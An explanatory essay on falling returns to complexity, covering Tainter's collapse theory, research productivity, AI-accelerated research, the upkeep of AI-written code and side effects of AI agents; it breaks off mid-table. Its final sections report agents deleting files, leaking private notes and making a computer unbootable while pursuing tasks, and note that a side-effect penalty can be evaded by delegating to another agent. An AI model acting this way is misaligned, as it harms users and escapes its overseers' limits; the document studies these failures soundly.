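Extra use is more likely to be a benefit when the person who decides on it also bears its downsides. Someone who heats a cold flat more because the new boiler is cheap to run pays for the extra gas and presumably thinks the warmth is worth it. The pollution harms others, but that harm is a small part of the total downside if the gas price includes a carbon tax.

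Academic papers are different because they also take up other people's time. Suppose a researcher thinks a submission is worth 20 hours of work to her career. If writing it takes 30 hours, she doesn't bother. If AI cuts the writing to 10 hours, she submits the paper and comes out 10 hours ahead. But if editors and reviewers spend 15 hours on it and nobody learns anything from it, everyone together is 5 hours worse off. If readers gain the equivalent of 50 hours, the same submission is well worth the reviewers' time. She would submit the paper in either case, because she neither spends the 15 hours nor gains the 50.

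Charging people for the burden they place on others can correct this. Stockholm introduced a congestion charge in 2006, and traffic into and out of the city centre fell by about a fifth. Drivers who valued their trip at more than the charge kept driving, on emptier roads. A journal could charge for submissions or limit how many each author makes in a year.

Courts can't use prices so freely. A higher filing fee would discourage weak lawsuits, but it would also stop people with strong claims and little money, unless the court waived the fee for them. Courts could instead hire more staff to screen complaints, but taxpayers would then pay for handling the extra lawsuits.

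## Rising complexity and falling returns in societies and research

A court that hires staff to screen complaints solves a problem by becoming a bigger organisation, and it must pay those staff every year. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter thinks whole societies develop this way. *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988) starts from four claims: societies are organisations for solving problems, they need energy to keep running, greater complexity requires more resources per person, and investment in complexity often reaches a point where each addition brings less benefit than the one before.

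Tainter uses "complexity" to mean the variety of a society's parts, such as its jobs, offices and technologies, plus the organisation that makes them work together. Suppose the town's first road inspector finds 100 dangerous holes a year, a second would find another 40 and a third another 10. Three inspectors would find an average of 50 holes each, but the marginal return from the third is only 10 holes for the same salary. He expects marginal returns to fall because people try the cheapest and most general solutions first.

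The third inspector may still be worth hiring if the harm from ten dangerous holes outweighs the salary. So falling returns can explain a collapse only if something keeps a society spending after the benefits no longer justify it. Tainter gives several reasons why this happens. Governments seldom abolish offices or cut taxes. Complexity also creates more work, as when officials close a tax loophole, lobbyists find another, and both sides hire more specialists. New problems also keep arising, and Tainter calls them "infinite in number and endless in variety" in the book's final chapter, reprinted in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*.

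A society in this position uses up its reserves on ordinary expenses, so a shock it would once have survived can destroy it. Its taxpayers also get less for their money and have less reason to defend it. Tainter calls the result a collapse if the society loses much of its complexity within a few decades.

A large fall in returns can cause only a small loss. *The Fundamental Question of Sustainability*, a set of slides by Tainter, puts the energy yield of American oil and gas at 100 units for each unit used in extraction in the 1940s, 23 in the 1970s and 15 today. Yet the share of energy left for other uses has fallen only from 99 to 93 per cent. The loss becomes severe at much lower yields, such as the 1.5 units he gives for tar sands, which leave only a third.

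### Rome after the conquests

Tainter's main example is the Western Roman Empire. From the third century BC, Rome financed new conquests with treasure from earlier ones. But it could seize a province's treasure only once, and then had to pay the garrison for centuries. Expansion largely stopped under Augustus, who died in AD 14, and after that the empire had to rely mainly on taxes from each year's harvest.

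Emperors who ran short of money put less silver in the denarius, the coin they used to pay soldiers. Under Domitian (81–96), a legionary earned 300 denarii a year and the coins were about 91 per cent silver, so his pay contained as much silver as 272 pure coins of the same weight. Septimius Severus (193–211) raised the pay to 400 denarii, but his coins were only 58 per cent silver, so the new pay contained only as much silver as 233 pure coins. By the 260s, a coin with a face value of two denarii was less than 5 per cent silver.

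The Roman army grew from about 300,000 men before 235 to 650,000 by the end of the fourth century, and the civil service also expanded. Taxes rose to pay for both. In some provinces farmers abandoned between a third and a half of the farmland, and some peasants welcomed the invaders. According to Tainter, the Germanic kingdoms that replaced Roman rule in the west resisted later invasions better and at lower cost.

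He infers that returns were falling from the fact that the empire spent more and more to stay as safe as before. But the return on an army is how much safer the empire was with it than it would have been without it. If Rome's enemies had become more dangerous, a large army that only held the frontier may have been worth more than the smaller one had been. A plague that began around 165 also killed up to a third of the people in some areas, which would have cut tax revenue however simple the government was.

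The eastern half of the empire had a similar government and lasted almost a thousand years longer. Tainter says this was because it was richer, had a shorter northern frontier to defend and bordered Persia, which would have taken over any territory it lost. In the seventh century, Arab conquests cost the eastern empire about half its revenue. It replaced most of its professional army with soldiers who farmed their own land, and people abandoned most of its cities. Tainter said on the podcast The Great Simplification that he knows of no other society that survived by simplifying.

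### Looking beyond famous collapses

Tainter tested his theory on Rome, the Maya of the southern lowlands and the Chaco society of the American Southwest, which he chose because they were among the best-known collapses. A sample of collapses can't show how many complex societies had falling returns and survived. He also argues that a society collapses only if no neighbour is strong enough to take it over. Otherwise he expects slow decline or a change of regime. Almost any fate is therefore compatible with the theory, which makes it hard to refute.

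Tainter acknowledges that returns may not always fall, and that a new source of energy or economic development can raise them again for a time. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), which models his idea mathematically, said the origins of collapse were still debated and unresolved three decades after his book.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) is a better test because it includes states that ended in any way. In its data on more than 300 premodern states, the risk that a state would end rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. The rise supports Tainter's view that societies become more fragile with age, but the levelling-off is harder to explain if the burden of complexity keeps growing. The data also don't show that complexity caused the rise.

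### Accidents and the ingenuity gap

Complexity can also cause sudden failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After a fault stopped the pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. They could have dealt with any one of these faults, but the combination misled them.

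The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, while twenty form 190. Safety devices are parts too, so adding one can create new ways for a system to fail. Tainter cites Perrow's work as evidence that the cost of preventing accidents must rise with complexity.

Air travel is a strong counterexample to simple versions of this argument. Perrow classed aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, and they have become far more complex since 1984. But Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Investigators studied each crash, and airlines and manufacturers changed their procedures and designs in response. So greater complexity is compatible with fewer accidents, at least where people can withstand failures and learn from them.

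The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon applied a similar idea to society as a whole in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000). He used "ingenuity" to mean practical ideas for solving technical and social problems. He argued that faster and denser connections between people, technologies and nature increase a society's need for ingenuity, while political conflict, weak markets and the limits of human thought restrict the supply. One of his examples is United Airlines Flight 232, which lost all its hydraulic controls in 1989. The crew had no procedure for this and had to work out how to steer with the engines alone. They reached a runway, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

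The need for ingenuity on the aircraft was clear before anyone knew how the flight would end, but a society's need is much harder to judge. If an analyst concludes that a country lacked ingenuity because it failed to solve a problem, calling this an ingenuity gap only restates the failure. Homer-Dixon's theory needs independent measures of the supply of ingenuity and the demand for it, and nobody has produced convincing ones for a whole society.

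### Research on chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018).

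The table gives their estimates of how fast progress per researcher fell and how often research effort would have to double to keep progress steady.

| Field | Measure of progress | Annual fall per researcher | Effort must double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Four major crops | Growth in yields | 4–6% | 12–17 years |
| Medicine | New drugs approved | 3.5% | 20 years |
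| US economy | Growth in productivity | About 5% | 13 years |

The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports an even faster fall within individual companies, averaging about 10 per cent a year.

Total progress can rise even as progress per researcher falls. Between 1970 and about 2015, research effort on new drugs rose roughly ninefold, while the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell to about a fifth, so the number approved each year nearly doubled. If research effort is treated as capability in the model of arrival and solving rates, these figures imply a solving exponent β of about 0.27. Solutions would keep coming faster, but if the number of problems grew in proportion to effort, problems would soon outpace solutions.

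The result for chips depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues used percentage growth, so going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts the same as going from two million to four million. In absolute terms, 18 times as many researchers produced chips with about three million times as many transistors. Someone who needs a certain number of calculations will care about the absolute increase. The result for crops is less ambiguous. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research effort rose between threefold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and the measure, so each unit of effort also added fewer tonnes per hectare.

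Falling returns in one field might not matter if people moved on to new fields. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually stops improving but expects the next one to take over, so that overall progress stays exponential. The figures for the US economy partly test this, because they include the new fields that replaced old ones. Growth did continue at a fairly steady rate, as Kurzweil would predict, but only because the number of researchers kept rising.

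### What patents show

Tainter has also looked for falling returns in patents. *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) found that the average team behind a US patent grew by about half between 1974 and 2005, while patents per inventor fell by about a fifth. In Gilbert's *The End of Invention?*, Tainter concludes that innovation is becoming "either unproductive or unaffordable" unless something unforeseen happens.

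Larger teams may mean that inventing has become harder, but they may also mean that companies now name people they used to leave out. If patents list three inventors instead of two, and each person appears on as many patents as before, patents per inventor fall by a third. This would happen even if the third person had always done the work without credit.

The trend reverses when research effort is measured in dollars. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matched patents to nearly every US company with employees and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies often relied on. But even in that group, output per dollar rose when measured by citations or breakthrough patents.

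They also estimated how many more patents a company produces when it spends more on research. Doubling research spending was associated with about 20 per cent more patents early in the period and about 39 per cent more by the 2010s. An extra dollar still bought fewer patents than the average dollar, as Tainter's theory predicts, but the gap had narrowed.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, however. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the number of US patents awarded each year rose almost sixfold between 1984 and 2015 without faster productivity growth, which may mean that companies were patenting smaller ideas. Fort and colleagues reply that the link between a company's patents and its own growth did not weaken. In their data, growth slowed because of other factors that affected companies in general, possibly including that companies benefited less from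 one another's ideas.

Patents are also only a step towards what people want, such as a medical treatment that works. Bloom and colleagues' figures for drugs and crops are closer to measuring solved problems. If Fort and colleagues are right that invention is doing well and later stages are not, more research may reduce the backlog less than its advocates hope.

### Cities and the pace of innovation

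Tainter expects problem-solving to slow down, but an influential theory of cities predicts that innovation must speed up. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo and colleagues compared cities of different sizes using the formula Y = Y₀N^β, where Y is something a city produces, N is its population and Y₀ is a constant. For many social and economic outputs, the exponent β was about 1.15, so a city with twice the population produces 2.22 times as much, or 11 per cent more per person.

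In the American data, bigger cities had more new patents per person, but also more new AIDS cases and serious crime per person. The exponents were 1.27 for patents, 1.23 for AIDS cases and 1.16 for crime, where an exponent above 1 means faster growth than population.

Bettencourt and colleagues then assumed that a city uses its output to grow. If upkeep is ignored, its population follows dN/dt = kN^1.15, where k is a constant. An exponent of 1 would give exponential growth at a steady percentage rate, but with 1.15 the rate rises as the city gets larger. The formula then gives an infinite population after a finite time, 1/(0.15g), where g is the current growth rate. For a city now growing by 2 per cent a year, that time is about 333 years.

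A city cannot grow infinitely large, so it must run short of resources before then. Its growth then stalls or reverses unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new cycle. A city ten times as large, with the same constants, would have only 236 years. Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that each major innovation must come sooner than the last.

That conclusion depends on how fast the city grows after each innovation, because the current growth rate alone determines the time to breakdown in this simplified formula. If an innovation let the larger city start again at 2 per cent, it would have another 333 years before breakdown. The intervals get shorter only if each cycle begins with faster growth than the one before. Bettencourt and colleagues cited the histories of New York and the world's population as evidence of accelerating cycles. But world population growth peaked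 at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

Critics have also questioned the exponents. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2011) found that size explains little of the difference in output per person between US cities, and that other curves fit the data about as well as a power law. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) defined the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in many different ways. The exponents changed with the boundaries, and most were close to 1.

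A third objection is that the exponents, even if they are right, come from comparing different cities at one time, while the prediction is about a single city as it grows. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy (2018) followed traffic delays in US cities over three decades and found that individual cities did not follow the curve obtained by comparing them. The evidence that large cities are unusually productive is much stronger than the evidence that innovation cycles keep getting shorter.

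### When AI makes research cheap

The figures on research productivity come from research done by people, and training more researchers is expensive. If AI makes research effort cheap, falling returns may matter much less. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy implies that a single tenfold increase in research effort would keep growth steady for about 43 years. Keeping it steady indefinitely on a fixed budget would require research effort to become about 5 per cent cheaper every year.

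Parts of AI are improving far faster than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

But more research effort can't always make up for lower quality. Tadepalli points out that standard economic models treat research effort as a single quantity, so that enough first-year students could do the work of one outstanding AI researcher. In his own model, if AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that only people can do still limit progress, and if it only becomes able to do more tasks, a fixed supply of computers is spread over more of them.

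AI research also has falling returns. Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, for example, and later improvements take more work. AI can overcome this by speeding up its own development only if the feedback is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much faster new improvements arrive when existing algorithms get 1 per cent better. With computers and human researchers held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster.

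That figure combines two effects. Better algorithms may make the next improvement harder or easier to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps find it. If the first effect contributed 0.5 per cent and the second 0.3, the total would be 0.8 and progress would gradually slow. If the second effect rose to 0.6, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. In ordinary industries, from farming to chip-making, only the first effect applies, and it is well below 1.

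Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress will accelerate only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual productivity increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, though it has been rising. Progress can still be fast below the threshold, but it then depends on a growing supply of computers, data or researchers.

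In Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration had a probability of about one-half, and the outcome depended mostly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient. Lasting acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so neither model justifies much confidence about whether acceleration will happen.

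Even if AI research accelerates, other research may not keep up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. An AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at developing drugs or raising crop yields. The backlog in medicine would then shrink far more slowly than we might expect from progress in AI.

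Cheap research would also address only part of Tainter's argument, because most solutions need upkeep after they are found. If AI helps the town invent ten new kinds of traffic sensor, somebody has to repair all ten, keep them working together and replace them when they wear out. Tainter (2014) argues in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* that societies need spare problem-solving capacity to cope with major challenges. AI could provide a lot of this capacity, unless maintaining earlier solutions takes up most of what it adds.

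## The upkeep of AI-written software

Software needs upkeep because the world around it changes, even though the program itself doesn't wear out as a traffic sensor does. A town's website for reporting potholes may fail when phone makers adopt a new photo format, or become unsafe when someone finds a flaw in a component it uses.

Meir Lehman and László Bélády began describing this pattern in 1974, and this work grew into eight "laws" of software evolution. The laws are generalisations about programs that do a job in the real world rather than solve a fixed puzzle. According to one law, such a program becomes less and less satisfactory unless its developers keep adapting it. These adaptations, by another law, make the program more complex unless someone works to keep it simple.

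Developers often add to the work by taking shortcuts. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham coined the term "technical debt" for this, and used the comparison with a loan to explain to his boss why their financial software needed reworking. A shortcut saves effort now, and the extra effort it adds to later changes is the interest. Suppose a developer copies the pothole form to make a streetlight form, which saves eight hours but adds an hour to every later correction. After eight corrections the saving is gone, but the shortcut still saves time overall if the council closes the site before then.

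*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by Barry Boehm that put maintenance at around 70 per cent of the total cost of software. A tool that only speeds up writing therefore leaves most of the cost unchanged. Suppose a team has 400 working hours a week, writing 1,000 lines takes 50 hours, and every 1,000 lines then need half an hour of upkeep a week. If the team starts with no code and writes whenever it isn't busy with upkeep, it has 800,000 × (1 − e^(−0.01t)) lines after t weeks. The program can't grow past 800,000 lines, because upkeep at that size would take all 400 hours.

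Upkeep takes half the team's time after about 69 weeks. If AI halves the writing time, that happens after about 35 weeks, and the limit is still 800,000 lines. The limit doubles only if AI halves the upkeep as well.

AI already writes most of the code at some companies. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing to go public. The effect on the backlog depends on how much upkeep this code needs and whether people or AI do it.

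### One change, from request to repair

Suppose the council asks an AI agent to let residents attach photos to their reports. The agent reads the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before adding it to the main code. It adds a ready-made library to shrink the photos. This saves writing a lot of code, but the council must now install the library's security updates for as long as the site uses it.

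Such additions seem to be common. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on software security, 60 per cent said AI tools had increased the number of outside components in their code, and 16 per cent said the opposite. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of the respondents worried about the upkeep that frequent component updates require, while 44 per cent felt prepared for it. The article's author runs a company that helped sponsor the survey.

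Next, somebody should review the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The council merges the change, and two days later residents complain that their photos appear sideways. A second pull request corrects the error.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often this happens in popular open-source projects. They looked for later changes to the same files within 30 days, and had people and an AI model check whether each one corrected the earlier change. Fixes were needed for 3.7 per cent of agents' merged changes, compared with 2.3 per cent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95 per cent interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived within a week.

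Developers can also revert a change, or remove it altogether. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that developers reverted 11.5 per cent of people's merged changes within 90 days, 14.5 per cent of those by the agent Devin and only 6.1 per cent of those by OpenAI's Codex. Three other agents did not differ significantly from people. Yet Codex had the highest rate of later fixes in the other study, at 5.5 per cent. Perhaps developers found its mistakes easier to correct than to remove, or perhaps they gave it different tasks. Both studies use changes from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer agents have since replaced those studied.

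### A short gain in speed

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study dated each adoption from the first Cursor settings file in the project's public history, then measured how far the project diverged from the trend among the comparison projects.

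In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 per cent, a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42 per cent, and both increases lasted.

This looks like technical debt, and the study's statistical model suggests that projects slow down when warnings or complexity increase. But in the same model, complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the gain in speed, far more than it did in these projects. He and colleagues suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Projects did remain faster in months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings. Debt therefore probably explains only part of the slowdown.

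Most of the extra warnings came from the extra code. After adjustment for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though the code was still about 9 per cent more complex. The tools in this study date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the increases may be quite different with late-2026 models.

### Defects per line and defects in total

Someone choosing between two agents should compare their defects per line, but the people who do the repairs have to deal with the total.

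*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents. Some agents introduced many more quality issues than others, but the gap largely disappeared after adjusting for how much code each agent had changed.

Measuring follow-up work per line of code can also mislead. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that none of the five agents' code needed measurably more follow-up work per line than people's code, and that Claude Code's needed much less. But the study counted later commits only to the file that each pull request had changed most, then divided that count by the lines changed in all the pull request's files. Claude Code's typical pull request was nearly ten times as long as a person's, so it would seem to need less work per line even if its most-changed file needed just as many corrections.

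A small rise in the share of changes that need a fix matters more when the number of changes also grows. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and 2.3 per cent need a fix, or 23 changes. If agents triple the number of changes and the rate rises to 3.7 per cent, 111 changes a month will need a fix. The higher rate alone would have raised the number to only 37.

The bug rates of agents' and people's code may already be converging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared the share of agents' and people's pull requests that later led to a bug, and found a significant difference in only one quarter. It suggests that a decline over time may be partly due to better models and to reviewers who have learned what to look for.

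Researchers disagree on whether AI-written code lasts longer than human code before someone changes it. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. When they treated every line as a separate case, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed code by the AI agent Devin sooner than human code. But one edit can replace hundreds of lines, so lines in the same project are not separate cases. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

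Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human-written code. That doesn't necessarily mean it was better, since developers may leave a line alone because it works or because they are afraid to change it.

### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The best recent evidence on code review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests, and the average active developer opened 2.1 times as many as in early 2025. The study attributes at least a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI.

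The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Pull requests | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
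| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Many of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

So far this has not caused a visible fall in quality. Reverts rose in number but made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. The study estimates that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. But counting reverts does not detect code that works today and will be hard to change in two years.

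Bug fixes per developer rose even faster, by a factor of 2.6. The company's backlog may have been shrinking if developers were fixing old bugs, but they may only have been keeping up if the bugs were in new AI-written code. He and colleagues had no records that could show which was happening. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence that the new code was not the main source of the bug-fixing work.

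Open-source projects have less money to handle the extra work. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on another Linux Foundation survey, of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming changes were "low quality or AI-generated", rising to nearly a third in large projects. That category includes good AI-written changes, so the estimates overstate the share of low-quality ones. Still, maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work.

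Better tools and filtering can reduce the load. The developers of curl complained in 2025 that useless AI-written security reports were overwhelming them, but by April 2026 their leader said these had stopped and good AI-assisted reports were increasing. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

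Security teams report both gains and losses. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that AI coding tools speed up security development by 17 per cent, while false alarms from scanning tools increase workloads by 30 per cent. These figures describe different tasks, so they can't be subtracted to give a net effect. In about three in five teams, security review could not keep up with code releases.

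In the same survey, the most common reason for delaying a known fix was the risk of breaking something (28 per cent), ahead of lack of time (22 per cent). An AI tool that writes more patches won't reduce that risk much, but one that tests them thoroughly might.

### When agents do the repairs

Agents already do part of the repair work. In 70 per cent of cases in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, the agent that made a faulty change also opened the pull request that fixed it. People added no commits to about three-quarters of those fixes. Agents therefore fixed a little over half of these faults without human edits, though a person may have noticed the fault and asked for the repair.

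Rahman and colleagues found instead that people make most of the changes to agents' code. The two results are compatible, because one covers corrections in the first 30 days and the other covers all changes over at least five months. Agents may be good at correcting recent mistakes while people still do most of the adapting that Lehman's laws predict. Both results come from code that agents wrote in 2025, and agents can probably do a larger share of the upkeep now.

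If AI makes software easier to rewrite, it also makes technical debt easier to fix. A bank that runs on a 40-year-old program in a language few people know could have an AI agent translate it, then run both versions on the same transactions and investigate every difference. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2024 that the company's AI tool had cut the work of upgrading a typical application to a newer version of Java from about 50 developer-days to a few hours. But Amazon sells that tool, and upgrading a program within one language is easier than translating it into another.

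The evidence that AI speeds up work is also weakest for old code. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Old systems often depend on rules that nobody wrote down, which an agent can't learn by reading the code. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation.

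AI review helps most when the reviewer doesn't share the writer's weaknesses. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's changes contain a serious bug. A reviewer that catches 80 per cent of these bugs leaves 2 per cent of changes faulty. But if the reviewer is a similar model that misunderstands the same things and catches only 30 per cent, 7 per cent of changes remain faulty. Tests, or a different model, may catch some of the bugs it misses.

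### Who will still know how to fix it

If agents write and repair most software, people may lose the skill to step in when an agent fails. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this "capability debt". He argues that managers see plausible AI output, conclude that they need fewer engineers, and stop training the beginners who would have become experts. He bases this argument on other people's research and presents no new data.

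Its evidence includes a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced developers working on their own large projects were 19 per cent slower with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The trial used early-2025 tools and measured speed, so it doesn't show that anyone lost skill. In the Linux Foundation's security survey, 82 per cent of practitioners said overreliance on AI was weakening developers' security skills, but the survey collected opinions and did not test anyone.

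The company study did measure how much practice developers get, and the result is mixed. They wrote far less of their code themselves, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. A company could check whether its engineers are losing the skill by occasionally asking them to repair a fault without AI, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

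## Side effects of AI agents

A bug in the council's website mostly harms the people who use it, but an AI agent that can delete files, send emails and log in to other computers can do damage far outside its task. Suppose the council's server is full and an official asks the agent to free some space. The agent completes the task by deleting the largest files, including the council's only photographs of a collapsed wall, which it needs for an insurance claim.

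The lost photographs are a side effect, a change an agent causes in its surroundings that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, gives the best-known example. A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round it takes longer and breaking it does not reduce the reward.

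The designer could subtract points for breaking a vase, but the room may also contain a cat, a laptop cable and wet paint. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. Amodei and his co-authors expected side effects that the designer hadn't listed to be harmful on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

An alternative is to penalise every change to the room, but "change" is hard to define. A spinning fan is always changing if the robot records the position of the blades, but not if the robot records only that the fan is on.

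### A penalty for changing what is possible

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed measuring change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer chooses some auxiliary goals besides the main task. For each possible action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after taking the action, and how well it could do so after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences over all the auxiliary goals:

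PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it pursued that goal as well as it could from then on. The agent then tries to maximise a reduced reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the main task, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Dividing by SCALE keeps the result the same if every auxiliary reward is doubled. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the total of the Q values for doing nothing as one natural choice for SCALE.

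Suppose the robot's auxiliary goals are to display flowers in the vase, shelve some books and recharge its battery. If it does nothing, it can still expect 8, 5 and 7 points for them, so SCALE is 20. In the table, each route is a single action and λ is 10.

| Action | Task reward | Flowers | Books | Battery | Penalty | Reduced reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
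| Straight route, breaking the vase | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Detour | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8.5 |

The detour takes longer and leaves the robot a little further from its charger, but it now earns more reward than the straight route, so the robot chooses it for any λ between about 3 and 180. With a smaller λ the robot breaks the vase, and with a larger one it stays where it is, because even the small penalty for the detour outweighs the reward. The fan no longer causes a problem, because the position of its blades doesn't affect whether the robot can shelve books.

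If the designer leaves out the flowers, breaking the vase carries no penalty and the robot takes the straight route again. This omission may matter less than it seems, because many different goals depend on the same things. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents more careful in small simulated worlds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's later thesis, reports that the method also works in more complex worlds.

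The penalty also applies to improvements. If a cat is about to knock the vase over and the robot catches the vase, the flowers score is 8, when it would have been 0 had the robot done nothing. The robot therefore gets the same penalty as it would for breaking a vase that was safe. Penalising only decreases would solve this, but the agent could then collect keys, passwords and money without penalty, because they raise its scores by making most goals easier to achieve.

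Another weakness is that the formula measures only what this agent could do. A robot that has no use for glasses would not be penalized for stepping on its owner's, and an agent might avoid the penalty by passing its work to a second agent that has none.

The agent must also be able to estimate the Q values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small puzzle in which an agent has to reach its goal without irreversibly moving a box. A computer can try every move in that puzzle, but this is impossible for an agent with a web browser, and the penalty misses any effect that the estimates leave out.

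### Carrying on regardless

Today's commercial agents follow written instructions and usually have no such penalty. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer to measure how often agents pursue a request when the circumstances should make them stop.

In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contained two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and running it deleted all the files. In another task, the user wanted to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the agent also sent them the private notes in the same document. In a third, the user asked for an impossible 20,000-gigabyte disk partition, and some agents tried so hard to create it that the computer could no longer start.

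| Model | Set out to do the harmful thing | Completed it |
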